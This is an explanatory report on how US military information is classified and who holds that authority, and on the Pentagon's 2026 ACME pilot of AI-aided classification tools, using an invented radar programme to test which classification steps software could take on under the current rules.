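# AI and the classification of military information: who decides, who answers, and who checks

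## How military information is classified, and who may decide

Classified information is information that a government protects at a set level because its disclosure could damage national security. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Only officials with written authority may make the initial decision to classify a fact at one of these levels. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools that help with such decisions. The classification rules predate these tools and still bind the officials who use them.

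Classifying military information means assigning it a secrecy level. Machine-learning engineers use "classify" to mean sorting data into categories, which is a different task even when the categories are Secret and Top Secret.

Most of the rules come from presidents, not Congress. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first executive order on the subject in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents issued others. The current one is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which revoked an order that President Clinton signed in 1995. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, issues the directives that implement the order. They bind every agency and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 2001* (2010). A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers certain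 nuclear information.

The Department of Defense also issues its own manuals. Volume 1 of its *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) used to contain the rules on who may classify information and how to write classification guidance for others. In January 2025 the department moved those rules to a separate manual, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), so older citations to Volume 1 for them are out of date.

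The order was still in force in August 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A*, as current on 6 August, cites it as the regulation's authority. The 2025 manual refers in several places to Executive Order 13526 "or successor order", so its drafters allowed for a replacement.

### The levels, and the damage that defines them

The levels differ by how much damage an official could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure. The second column below uses the order's wording. The other two columns come from a table in the 2025 manual that is meant to help officials choose a level.

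| Level | Expected damage | Effect on a capability | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential | Damage | Forces cannot perform one or more primary functions | Obstacles to making or running policy |
| Secret | Serious damage | Forces cannot perform a significant proportion of primary functions | Disclosure of significant military plans; disruption of foreign relations |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Catastrophic loss of an operation, capability or service | Armed aggression against the US or its allies; loss of life |

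The order defines "damage to the national security" as harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, taking into account the information's sensitivity, value, utility and provenance. It does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave". The manual's table helps a little, but much of it replaces one adjective with another, and an official still has to judge what a "significant proportion" of functions is. Two competent people could both read the rules correctly and still classify the same fact differently, one as Secret and the other as Top Secret.

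### The four conditions

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection, and at what level. Under the Obama administration's order, it is valid only if all of these hold:

1. An original classification authority, meaning an official with written authority for such decisions, is making it.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or somebody produced it for the government.
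3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories. These are military plans, weapons systems or operations; foreign government information; intelligence activities, sources and methods; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; the safeguarding of nuclear materials; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations; and weapons of mass destruction.
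4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and is able to identify or describe the damage.

The 2025 manual adds a fifth condition for the Pentagon, that no other official has already classified the same information. Officials check this by searching an index of existing guidance at the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's technical library.

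The first three conditions exclude little inside a weapons programme, where nearly every document belongs to the government and fits at least one category. The fourth excludes the most, since an official who can say only that a document feels sensitive has not met it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B*, the official need not write down the damage at the time, but must be able to support the decision in writing later if somebody challenges it or demands access to the information. The Pentagon is now stricter. Its officials must enter every original decision in a guide (within a year, if they first issued it as a quick memorandum), and every classified line in a guide must carry a short "Damage" statement. A decision made under the 2025 manual should therefore leave a written reason, which gives anyone who later checks whether a person or a tool chose the right level more than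 the label to check against.

The Department of Defense's manual has pages of questions to help officials judge the damage that disclosure would cause. They include whether the system does something better, faster or cheaper than anything like it, whether other countries have reached the same point or know how far the United States has got, and how long the lead will last. Officials also consider whether a particular figure would help somebody build a countermeasure, and whether classification can protect the information at all if anyone with binoculars can see it. Most of the answers are not in the document under review. They depend on the state of the art, including unpublished work in friendly and unfriendly countries, so the manual directs officials to consult technical and intelligence specialists. Someone who has only the document lacks much of the evidence, however well they read it.

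### What to do when in doubt

Under the order, an official must not classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to do so. If the doubt concerns the level, the official must choose the lower one. The first rule was already in the 1995 order as Clinton issued it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Both rules point towards less secrecy, but they are rather weak. The order does not define "significant doubt", and it specifies that the first rule creates no right that a court can enforce. Both rules also apply only if an official admits to having a doubt.

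As a temporary exception, an employee or contractor who produces something that seems to need classification, but has no authority to classify it, must protect it in the meantime and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority. That agency has 30 days to decide, and it applies the doubt rules when it does.

### Who may hold the authority

The order defines an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing". The President and Vice President have this authority by virtue of their office, and agency heads and other officials have it if the President designates them. Anyone else must have it delegated to them.

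Each delegation of classification authority must be in writing and identify the official by name or position. That official cannot redelegate it except as the order provides. Agencies must keep delegations to the minimum necessary and report them to the Information Security Oversight Office. At the Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the military departments can delegate authority up to Top Secret. A few senior security officials, including the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, can delegate authority for Secret and below if they hold Top Secret authority themselves.

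A commander with the authority therefore can't delegate it to a staff officer, even for a busy week. A deputy may use it only during the commander's absence, after being formally designated to act in the position and certifying in writing that they have had the training. New applicants must show that nobody higher in the chain of command who already has the authority could meet the need by issuing or revising a guide. They must also have enough expertise and information to decide well.

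Officials must complete training before they first use their authority to classify information, and then once every calendar year. The course covers the standards for classifying information, the limits on classification, the need to avoid over-classification (protecting information more than the rules require), and the penalties for classifying information improperly. An official who misses a year loses the authority until they complete the course, unless the agency grants a waiver for unavoidable circumstances. Pentagon officials are accountable to the Secretary of Defense for what they classify.

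Under the current text, software cannot hold this authority, because a program is not an individual, occupies no position, and cannot certify that it has attended a course. But the official can have help, since the rules already separate preparing a decision from making it. The staff who draft guides and submit information to the official for decision take the same annual training, and the Department of Defense's manual specifies that the training gives them no power to make original classification decisions.

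### Guides, and the people who mark documents

The order lets only a small number of officials decide what is classified, but anyone who writes about a secret programme has to mark what they write. Writers learn what the officials decided from the security classification guide, a document in which an original classification authority lists the facts about a programme and the classification level of each.

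An official must approve each guide personally and in writing. The official must either be responsible for the programme or be the agency's senior classification official, and must hold classification authority at the highest level in the guide. For each element of information, the guide gives a level, a reason from the eight categories, and a date or event for declassification, which is the decision that the information no longer needs protection. The manual forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret". It also requires three short statements under every classified line: why the information is valuable, what damage disclosure would do, and how a writer can refer to the subject without revealing anything classified. Officials must review their guides at least every five years.

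The manual states that when a line in a guide lacks detail, users interpret it for themselves, which results in over-classification or under-classification (too little protection). It also requires officials to supply each guide in machine-readable form, for now as a spreadsheet whose content must match the version that people read.

Derivative classification means marking a new document according to decisions already made in a classification guide or source document. It does not require original classification authority. People who do it must respect the original decisions, list their sources when there are several, and take training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification. They must also identify themselves on each document they mark, by name and position or by a personal identifier, so that their identity is immediately apparent. Since the guide identifies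 the official who approved it, a properly marked document can be traced to both the person who marked it and the official who decided that the information was classified.

If existing guidance covers a fact, marking it is derivative classification, which a trained employee can do. Otherwise, the decision is original classification and has to go to an official with the authority to make it. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the same distinction to items that are harmless individually but reveal something secret in combination.

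### How long secrecy lasts

Each original classification decision must set a date or event that ends the classification. The official first looks for one within ten years. If there is none, the period is normally ten years, but the official can set a date up to 25 years away if the information will stay sensitive for longer. Information that would reveal a human intelligence source, or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified for up to 75 years. The period depends on how long the information stays sensitive, not on its classification level, so a Top Secret attack plan may need protection for a month and a Confidential technical figure for decades.

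A general deadline applies in addition to these individual dates. Classified records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically on 31 December of the year 25 years after their origin, whether or not anybody has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt information in nine categories, including cryptologic systems, war plans still in effect and state-of-the-art weapons technology. Exempt records then generally face another deadline at 50 years. Declassification doesn't automatically make a Pentagon document public, because the department requires a separate review before release.

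### A worked example

Take an invented air-defence radar. The director of the radar programme holds Top Secret original classification authority, and on 1 March 2026 she approves a guide with three lines. (A real guide would have many more, with all three explanatory statements under each classified one.)

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | Damage from disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
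| The radar exists and is in service | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | None |
| Its maximum detection range | Secret | Weapons systems | 1 March 2036 | An enemy could plan flights outside its coverage |
| A frequency band in which jamming blinds it | Top Secret | Vulnerabilities | 1 March 2051 | An enemy could disable a region's air defence before an attack |

The manual's checklist of items to consider includes both range and jamming, but it does not determine their classification. The director has to find out whether the range is already public, whether a rival could measure it, and what a rival would do with it. If she had significant doubt about whether to classify the weakness as Top Secret or Secret, she would have to choose Secret. An official with authority to classify only up to Secret could not approve this guide, even though two of its three lines fall within that authority.

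In June an analyst writes a report on an exercise. The first paragraph mentions that the radar took part, so he marks it Unclassified. The second gives the radar's maximum range, so he marks it Secret, and the report as a whole becomes Secret. He puts his name and position on the report, cites the guide, and copies the declassification date of 1 March 2036. He doesn't have to work out the damage disclosure would cause, because the director has already done that. If he thinks she was wrong, he can challenge the decision, but he can't mark the report differently on his own.

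Now he wants to add a sentence about the jamming. That sentence would make the whole report Top Secret and push its declassification date to 2051. The order directs him, whenever practicable, to write so that the material can circulate at the lowest possible level. He therefore puts the sentence in a separate annex and leaves the main report at Secret.

So far this is close to looking things up in a table, but two other sentences in his draft are harder to classify. In one, he records that the radar picked up a target at 290 kilometres. The guide has no line for individual detections, and whether this one reveals the radar's maximum range depends on how the exercise went. In the other, he records that the crew needed forty minutes to restart the radar after a power cut. An enemy would want to know this, but the guide doesn't cover it. The analyst has no authority to decide whether it is classified,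 so he protects the sentence as if it were and sends it to the director's office, which has 30 days to decide.

### Secrecy as a cover

Suppose the radar's weakness exists because the programme office skipped a test. The director can still classify the frequency band, since an enemy could use it, but not a memorandum about the skipped test to spare her office embarrassment. The Obama administration's order forbids anyone to classify information or keep it classified to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. Officials who break the rule face sanctions.

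The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose. If the memorandum also names the frequency band, that part is properly Top Secret, and an official who wants to hide the rest can cite it as a legitimate reason. To limit this, the order requires each portion of a document to be marked separately, so that one secret sentence does not automatically make the embarrassing ones classified. But the markings don't show why someone chose them. To find that out, a reviewer needs the official's account of the damage disclosure would cause, and must check whether it fits the passage.

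### British and NATO information

If the British government had supplied the range figure in confidence, its classification would not have been the director's decision. The Department of Defense's manual gives classification authority over information from a foreign government or international organisation to the originator, so the United Kingdom decides for a British document and NATO for a NATO document. The United States keeps the original marking or assigns a US level that protects the information at least as well. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure would cause damage. The analyst must then carry the protection over into his report, and neither he nor the director can lower it based on their own view of the harm.

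## What the Pentagon wants AI to do, and why

On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. He made the Secretary of the Air Force the executive agent, the official who runs the pilot for the whole department. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the memo ordering the pilot went to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defence agencies. The Air Force secretary has 180 days, until 3 April 2027, to deploy a limited version.

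The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the pilot, and the chief information officer helps with cybersecurity and with expanding the system. Feinberg also told the under secretary to issue supporting policies. The service that built ACME therefore runs its trial, and the office that oversees the trial writes the rules for it. (The memo refers to the "DoW", or Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

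If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg plans for ACME to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, according to a copy of his memo reviewed by the news site DefenseScoop (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). That could mean a database that records what officials have decided, or a system that decides in their place, which the current rules don't allow.

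### From paper guides to a database

The Air Force's work on ACME is tied to an earlier project called Battering Ram. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force director of security, described it at a 2025 technology conference in Virginia. *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports his speech.

Beauchamp complained that most security classification guides are on paper, so someone who writes a new guide can't easily compare it with others. Some are also so ambiguous that a reader could conclude from the same guide that a document is unclassified or Top Secret.

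Battering Ram digitises a paper guide and uses the standard format of such guides to identify each element. Beauchamp wanted the results in a database that lists the conditions that make a piece of information unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. The programme's own staff, the people who later operate the equipment and those working on other programmes that connect to it could then apply the guide sensibly.

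Suppose an old guide gives the maximum range of the previous section's invented radar as "Unclassified to Secret", the kind of entry that the 2025 manual now forbids. Software can copy those words into a database, but they don't specify when the range is unclassified and when it is Secret. Perhaps the rounded figure in a sales brochure is unclassified and the measured figure is Secret. If the programme director supplies that condition, the database records an authorised official's decision. If a language model infers the condition from guides to similar radars and no official approves it, software has made an original classification decision, even if everyone involved thinks of the job as data entry.

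Battering Ram was unfinished when Beauchamp spoke, and officials were still working on contracts for it. On 28 August 2026 the Air Force posted a request for information about ACME, asking companies what they could offer before the government committed to buying anything. Answers were due on 4 September. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the notice refers to the "ACME/Battering Ram effort". The Air Force is seeking vendors who can show technical maturity, and it welcomes companies from outside the traditional defence industry.

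A week is very little time to describe a system for handling military secrets, unless a company has already built something similar. ACME may also be incomplete. Lawrence says the Air Force recently developed it, but the Air Force was still asking vendors for help with it about five weeks before Feinberg's order. Some parts may well work already, while others may exist only as requirements.

According to the notice, ACME should support Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the military's effort to connect sensors and forces across the services so they can share data quickly. ACME should also manage the "end-to-end lifecycle" of classification under Executive Order 13526 and the rules that implement it. That lifecycle presumably runs from an official's first decision to classify information, through every document that repeats it, to declassification decades later.

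### Earlier attempts

The Pentagon has wanted something like this for years. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) describes a request for software that would help determine a document's classification level and who should have access to it. The software would work inside products such as Microsoft Office and stop people from sharing documents they shouldn't. If a reader was allowed to see only part of a document, it would redact the rest automatically.

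In 2023 the Air Force hired the company Polysentry to build a platform that sorts complex documents and tags them with classification markings. The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023) explains that the platform would use natural language processing and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) and follow policies that the customer can adjust. The U.S. Army later asked vendors about AI that could learn from classification and declassification guides and give "initial declassification determinations". The Army also wanted the AI to recognise information about nuclear weapons, which a separate statute protects, so that nobody released it by accident.

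The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security carried out another Pentagon project, on declassification. J.D. Smith, who headed a Pentagon records and declassification division, presented it in June 2024. Federal News Network reported his example that an Agriculture Department document may mention a "kiloton of grain", while a Pentagon document may use "kiloton" to describe a nuclear weapon. A search for the word finds both, so a useful tool has to tell them apart. Smith said that the project had proved the concept. According to June 2024 slides published by the Public Interest Declassification Board (2024), a panel that advises the President, the developers worked at the unclassified level, so the demonstration didn't involve real secrets.

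The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has already merged its own guides. Brad Gates, who worked on the project, spoke about it at a workshop on automating declassification held by NPEC (2023), a non-proliferation research group. Merging guides is much easier for one agency with one main line of work than for the whole Pentagon, where hundreds of officials write guides on everything from submarines to satellites.

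In all of these projects, people had already made the underlying decisions, and the task was to organize those decisions or apply them to documents. None of the requests was for software that would decide whether a new fact needs protection.

### A database, or a system that decides?

Most of the evidence supports the first reading. A deputy secretary can't amend a presidential order with a memo, and the order reserves original classification for authorised officials. The Air Force's notice places ACME under the same order. The wording also fits, since people consult a reference, and Feinberg described the tools as "artificial intelligence-aided". Beauchamp describes Battering Ram as a database that holds officials' decisions.

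But a searchable database of the guides wouldn't do everything Feinberg asked for, because a person would still have to read and mark each document. His memo orders the "initial small-scale deployment of an automated security classification capability", and the August notice called for replacing a "manual, human-intensive" process. ACME will therefore probably propose markings as well, as the Polysentry platform was supposed to. Where a guide clearly covers the fact in question, this is derivative classification, and the marking still rests on the official's decision.

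The word "authoritative" is harder to interpret. Under the 2025 manual, each guide has both a spreadsheet and a version for people to read, so someone can find a mistake in one by comparing it with the other. Once ACME is the single authoritative reference, there may be no second version to compare it with. Suppose the software misreads a smudged "S" as a "U" while digitising the radar guide. Every analyst who looks up the range will then find it listed as unclassified and have no reason to doubt it, so the range will in effect have been released without anyone deciding to release it.

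Whether ACME only records decisions therefore depends on who approves its entries, which the public accounts of the memo don't make clear. ACME would stay within the current order if no entry took effect until the responsible official signed it. Letting entries take effect unless somebody objects would be a much bigger change, and it wouldn't require reprogramming the tool.

The Pentagon also hasn't disclosed which AI models the pilot will use. It did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about the models, or about whether it had concerns about using AI to manage sensitive information. The department has several models to choose from. ExecutiveGov notes that it signed agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks. It has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform.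 ExecutiveGov doesn't link any of these products to ACME.

What the models will do matters just as much. Recognising which column of a guide contains the declassification date is fairly easy. Judging whether a sentence in an exercise report reveals the radar's maximum range is much harder, and a model that reliably finds the date may still be poor at making that judgement.

Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), dated 24 November, is tagged with ACME's name. According to its summary, officials want to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage. "Rolls out" might refer to the first deployment, which would be more than four months early, or just to the order to begin one.

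### The size of the job

The August notice put the Pentagon's paper backlog at roughly 140 million pages, Lawrence reports. Most of it is presumably old records awaiting declassification review. Experienced officials currently do that review by reading each page and deciding based on the guides, according to Beauchamp.

The table shows how much work this would be at different reading speeds. Both the reading times and the reviewer's 2,000-hour work year are assumptions.

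| Time per page | Total hours | Staff-years | Time needed by 200 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 1.2 million | 580 | 3 years |
| 2 minutes | 4.7 million | 2,300 | 12 years |
| 5 minutes | 11.7 million | 5,800 | 29 years |

These figures cover a single reading by one person. They leave out second reviews, any new paper that arrives, and the time it takes to consult another agency or a foreign government whose information appears on the page. But some boxes will contain hundreds of routine pages that a reviewer can clear at a glance.

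Software can't read paper until someone has scanned it. At an assumed 60 pages a minute, scanning 140 million pages would take about 39,000 hours, or 19 staff-years. Old files with staples, carbon copies and handwriting would take longer, but even at a tenth of that speed, the job would take fewer than 200 staff-years. Reading takes up most of the staff time, so a tool that could safely do some of it would save a lot of work.

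The 25-year deadline for permanently valuable classified records applies even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies review the records to find what they want to exempt. Beauchamp misstated this when he told his audience that officials legally must review all classified documents after 25 years. An agency that falls behind on its reviews may miss a page that still needs protection, while historians wait for thousands of pages that don't need it.

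The backlog is a good reason to automate some of the review, but a weak reason to change how officials make original classification decisions. Reviewers apply existing guides, so they could clear all 140 million pages with a faster tool without any change in how the hundreds of officials with original classification authority work.

### The case against manual classification

Feinberg also wrote that outdated procedures were "endangering" the department's mission. In his view, they cause incorrect classifications, which burden the department's systems, make it harder for those systems to work together, and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes" (separate systems whose users can't see each other's information). He added that delays in releasing information erode public trust.

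The Air Force notice made a similar case. According to Lawrence, it said that officials with original classification authority use rather archaic programs, and that the results include outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification.

People outside the department have made some of these criticisms for years. In 2018 Mark Bradley, who then led the Information Security Oversight Office, said that classification systems were overburdened and varied widely, even within a single agency. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that officials made most decisions about entire documents when they could have marked or redacted specific information. The order requires separate markings for each portion, so a good deal of over-classification may come from people not following an existing rule. Software could help because,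 unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't tire partway through a long document and mark the rest Secret.

The government spent more than $18.3 billion on security classification in fiscal year 2017, according to FCW, and contractors spent another $1.5 billion. Government spending had almost doubled since 2009. But these figures cover the entire system, including the protection of information that everyone agrees should be secret, so they don't show how much the department would save by correcting its mistakes.

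Higher secrecy makes information harder to store and share. Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024) explains that anyone who stores Secret or Top Secret data needs inspections and intrusion detection systems. The requirements are stricter for a special access programme, which restricts information to a smaller group of people than its classification level alone would. In 2021 the Pentagon began a pilot to give contractors more access to such programmes, because they couldn't easily get the material they needed for everyday work.

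Military space programmes are the best-known example. In late 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memo to reduce the use of special access status so that the United States could share more with allies and industry. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, said the memo "completely rewrites" a policy whose roots go back 20 years, as ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs* reports.

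Almost a year later, on 11 December 2024, the head of US Space Command said that no weapon system had completed the new process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *over-classification* coverage. This supports Feinberg's view that the department is too slow to share information, but it is weaker support for his remedy. The delay came after senior officials had already agreed to relax the rules. A database of classification levels wouldn't have lifted the special access restrictions, which apply in addition to the level, and someone would still have had to decide that each system could do without them.

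Some data is inaccessible for reasons other than classification. In February 2024 the same magazine reported that the Air Force's cloud-based "data lakes" were turning into "data swamps", full of material that nobody had catalogued. Lowering the classification of those files wouldn't make them easier to find.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the memo's concerns about over-classification and stovepipes were right, but warned that AI could make mistakes faster. He said coalition partners may not get over-classified information in time to use it. He also said the vast majority of information probably isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to cause much worry. If so, the pilot could begin with material where errors do little harm, but success there wouldn't show that ACME can handle more sensitive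 material.

### How good is the evidence on human error?

Almost everyone who has examined the American classification system has concluded that it keeps too much secret. The evidence is plentiful, but much of it is expert judgment, and it doesn't show how often a trained person using a classification guide picks the wrong level.

In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz thought that the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information "by perhaps as much as 90 percent". Goitein (2023) quoted this estimate in testimony to a Senate committee, along with an earlier report that had found "innumerable specific instances" of unnecessary secrecy. The task force was estimating how much secrecy the country would be better off without, not how many documents were incorrectly marked under the rules of the time. Many of the people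 who marked the documents may have followed their guides perfectly.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Classified Information* (1993) that the government held so much classified material because it had unnecessarily delayed declassification. Officials often set no date or event to end the secrecy, and they exempted most material from automatic declassification because they considered the maximum period too short. As a result, the public would have to wait at least 30 years for most of it. The current order sets firmer deadlines, so the finding is a poor guide to practice in 2026.

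A government-wide review that began in 2010 led the Pentagon to eliminate about 20 percent of its classification guides outside the most tightly restricted programmes, according to ClearanceJobs (2016), a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances. A department can drop a guide because its programme has ended or because another guide covers the same ground, so the figure doesn't mean that 20 percent of the Pentagon's classification decisions were wrong.

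The Energy Department got further in the 1990s. After a year of work, its reviewers recommended declassifying hundreds of categories of information, and the department declassified most of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy System to Undergo “Thoughtful Scrutiny”*. This is the strongest evidence that classification guides can require too much secrecy, because the reviewers had the relevant expertise and the department accepted most of their advice.

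These findings concern several different failures, and it helps to separate them, again with the invented radar.

| What goes wrong | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A writer misapplies a good guide | The analyst marks the secret range Unclassified | The Air Force notice claims high error rates; Lawrence's account gives no figure |
| The guide protects too much | The director makes a range Secret although it is already in a public brochure | The Energy Department's review; the Seitz task force's estimate |
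| Secrecy lasts too long | The range stays Secret after the military has retired the radar | GAO's 1993 findings |
| Guides are unnecessary or out of date | Two offices keep guides to the same radar | The Pentagon's 20 percent reduction |

ACME could plausibly reduce the first kind of error, and a searchable database would make duplicate guides and expired dates much easier to spot. ACME would not fix the second kind, because a tool that correctly follows an overcautious guide will still over-classify. It may even make over-classification worse, since an analyst who thinks a rule is silly might ask the director about it, whereas software that marks thousands of documents an hour will just apply it.

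Officials have long known about overcautious classification guides. In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that eliminating risk entirely was "not an acceptable basis" for a guide, since it encourages over-classification and restricts information sharing. The guidance asks officials to manage risks by weighing how likely a disclosure is to do harm and how bad the harm would be (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

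To find out how often people misapply guides, someone would have to sample documents, have specialists agree on the right level for each portion, and compare those levels with the original markings. Under-classification would need a separate check, because reviewers who read only classified documents will never see secrets wrongly marked Unclassified. An evaluation of ACME will need these error rates for people doing the same work. A tool that gets 5 percent of portions wrong would be worse than analysts who get 3 percent wrong, but much better than analysts who get 20 percent wrong. Readers can't tell from the notice's complaint about high error rates which of these situations the Pentagon is in.

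### What Congress asked for

Congress had also pushed for better technology. The Sensible Classification Act of 2023 became law as part of that year's defence authorisation bill. In June 2024, while Congress was pressing the Biden administration to implement the law, a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Clare Martorana, the federal government's chief information officer. Federal News Network reports that the senators asked for an update on efforts to develop technology to support both classification and declassification. They hoped it would save work, keep better track of classified records and help restore public trust.

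ACME fits that request fairly well, since it covers both ends of the process. But the senators asked for technology to support classification, and their letter does not endorse letting software make the decisions. They also wrote to an official whose responsibilities span the government, while ACME is a Pentagon system. A State Department reviewer who needs to know whether a military fact is still secret would benefit only if the Pentagon shared the database.

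Some senators wanted to go further and narrow the criteria for classification. The bipartisan Classification Reform for Transparency Act, described in Defense One's *Senators take another crack at solving over-classification* (2024), would have set up a task force to do this and made it harder for agencies to exempt records from automatic declassification.

The bill's supporters and Feinberg both complain about over-classification, but they disagree about its source. An older argument over the Public Interest Declassification Board's proposals raised the same question. The board had concentrated on the growing volume of records and the backlog. The Federation of American Scientists' *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System* replied that the hardest problem "has nothing to do with efficiency or productivity". People inside and outside the government disagree about what should be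 secret, and the article's example was whether to reveal the number of American troops in Afghanistan. A faster system can't resolve that disagreement, but it can ensure that everyone in the department gives the same answer. That helps if the official who wrote the entry was right, but spreads the mistake if they were wrong.

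## Choosing which steps to hand to a machine

An analyst who marks a report finds the line in a classification guide that covers each sentence, checks that no other guide contradicts it, chooses a level and puts their name on the result. If no line fits, an official has to make a new classification decision, and years later somebody has to decide whether the secret still needs protection. Software could help with all of these steps, but its mistakes could range from wasting a few minutes to permanently exposing a secret on the internet.

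| Step | Judgment it takes | Do the rules require a person? | Can staff undo a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the relevant guide line | Whether the line covers this sentence | No | Usually, if the writer reads the line |
| Spot conflicts between guides | Whether two lines concern the same fact | Only to resolve the conflict | Yes |
| Suggest a marking | Whether the sentence reveals a protected fact | Yes, to accept or reject it | Yes, until the document circulates |
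| Apply a derivative marking unaided | The same, with nobody checking | Yes, a trained and identified one | If too high, yes; if too low, only while every reader has clearance |
| Draft a new guide | Which facts matter, and why | Only to approve it | Easily before approval; afterwards, documents repeat the error |
| Make an original decision | What harm disclosure would do | Yes, an authorised official | If too high, yes; if too low, not once the fact is out |
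| Declassify | Whether the harm has passed | Yes, unless a date or deadline ends the secrecy | Rarely, after public release |

### Finding and comparing guide lines

The Obama administration's order doesn't require a person to do the search. When the radar analyst from the earlier example looks up the maximum range, a program can show him the Secret line, and he can check whether it fits. If the program shows him the wrong line, he loses a few seconds.

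An empty result is more dangerous, because the analyst may take it to mean that the fact is unclassified and release something an enemy would want to know. The guide doesn't cover the forty minutes the crew needed to restart the radar, so a search should find nothing. The program should then tell him to protect the sentence and send it to the director's office, as the rules already require.

Comparing guides is an even better job for software. Suppose the Navy puts the same radar on ships, and its guide lists the maximum range as Confidential. Two writers could each follow their own guide correctly and mark the same number differently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* rules for agencies encourage guide writers to consult other offices and agencies with similar activities. Writers can't easily compare guides on paper, as Beauchamp complained in the speech that AFCEA reported,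 but a program could compare every pair of lines overnight.

The program would still have to work out whether the Navy's line and the Air Force's line concern the same quantity, since engineers measure a radar's range in several ways. A false alarm would lead only to a phone call. But the program shouldn't settle the conflict itself, even by a cautious-sounding rule such as always choosing the higher level. That would overrule one of the two officials, and the order requires officials to choose the lower level when they have significant doubt.

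### Suggesting a marking, or applying it

The Pentagon's 2018 request for classification software allowed the tool to suggest markings but required the user "to ultimately define a security classification marking", according to The Register's *I see you're trying to leak a file!*. The tool could base its suggestions on "dirty words" (terms on a watch list) or on markings already in the document. The Pentagon wanted a commercial product that could handle up to 25,000 users at once.

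A watch list is a crude guide to secrecy. It would flag "kiloton" in a report about grain and miss the sentence about the 290-kilometre detection, which contains no suspicious word. The Register explained at the time that machines couldn't quite judge sensitivity because they had no real understanding of human text. That objection is much weaker now that there are language models. A current model could probably recognise that a detection at 290 kilometres reveals something about maximum range, and prompt the analyst to say whether the target was at the edge of the radar's coverage, which the analyst may know even though the document doesn't state it.

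In 2023 the Air Force contracted with Polysentry for a system called AI-Enabled Classification Operations, or AI-COP. The Defense Post's account of how the system tags documents doesn't mention a user who makes the final choice. A short contract announcement may simply leave that detail out, but it matters because the tool does the analyst's job unless he has to confirm its tags.

The company developed AI-COP with the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which makes the problem harder. The order does not change the Atomic Energy Act's requirements, so a tool for that office would need to identify which facts fall under the Act before applying any marking under the order.

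The order requires "persons who apply derivative classification markings" to take training and identify themselves for each action, which software can't do. But the order doesn't specify how closely the person must look, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that an employee who runs such a tool on a folder of documents is the person applying the markings, even if nobody checks its work. If she put her name on 10,000 documents in an eight-hour shift, she would satisfy the wording of the requirement but have less than three seconds for each document, which would defeat most of the requirement's purpose.

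The risk also depends on what happens after marking. If software marks a Top Secret paragraph as Secret but the file stays on a Top Secret network, everyone who opens it has the necessary clearance, and staff can correct the marking later. If the marking automatically allows the file to move to a Secret network or to an ally, staff may not notice the mistake until the file has left. The 2018 request combined suggested markings with controls on who could open a file. Keeping these functions separate, at least at first, would give people time to catch errors.

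### Drafting a guide

The order requires an official to approve each guide "personally and in writing", but anyone can prepare the draft, as Pentagon staff already do. A language model could fill in the standard format, copy the relevant category from the order and propose a declassification date. It could also look through exercise reports for facts that writers keep asking about, such as the restart time, and suggest new lines in the guide to cover them. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages originators to consult the people who use their guides, and a list of those people's questions would be an easy way to start.

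Deciding which facts matter is harder. A model that learns from old guides will tend to reproduce their choices. If maximum range was classified Secret out of habit in ten earlier guides, the model will probably classify it Secret in the eleventh, even if the manufacturer prints the figure in a brochure. The director may well miss this, because a familiar entry looks right.

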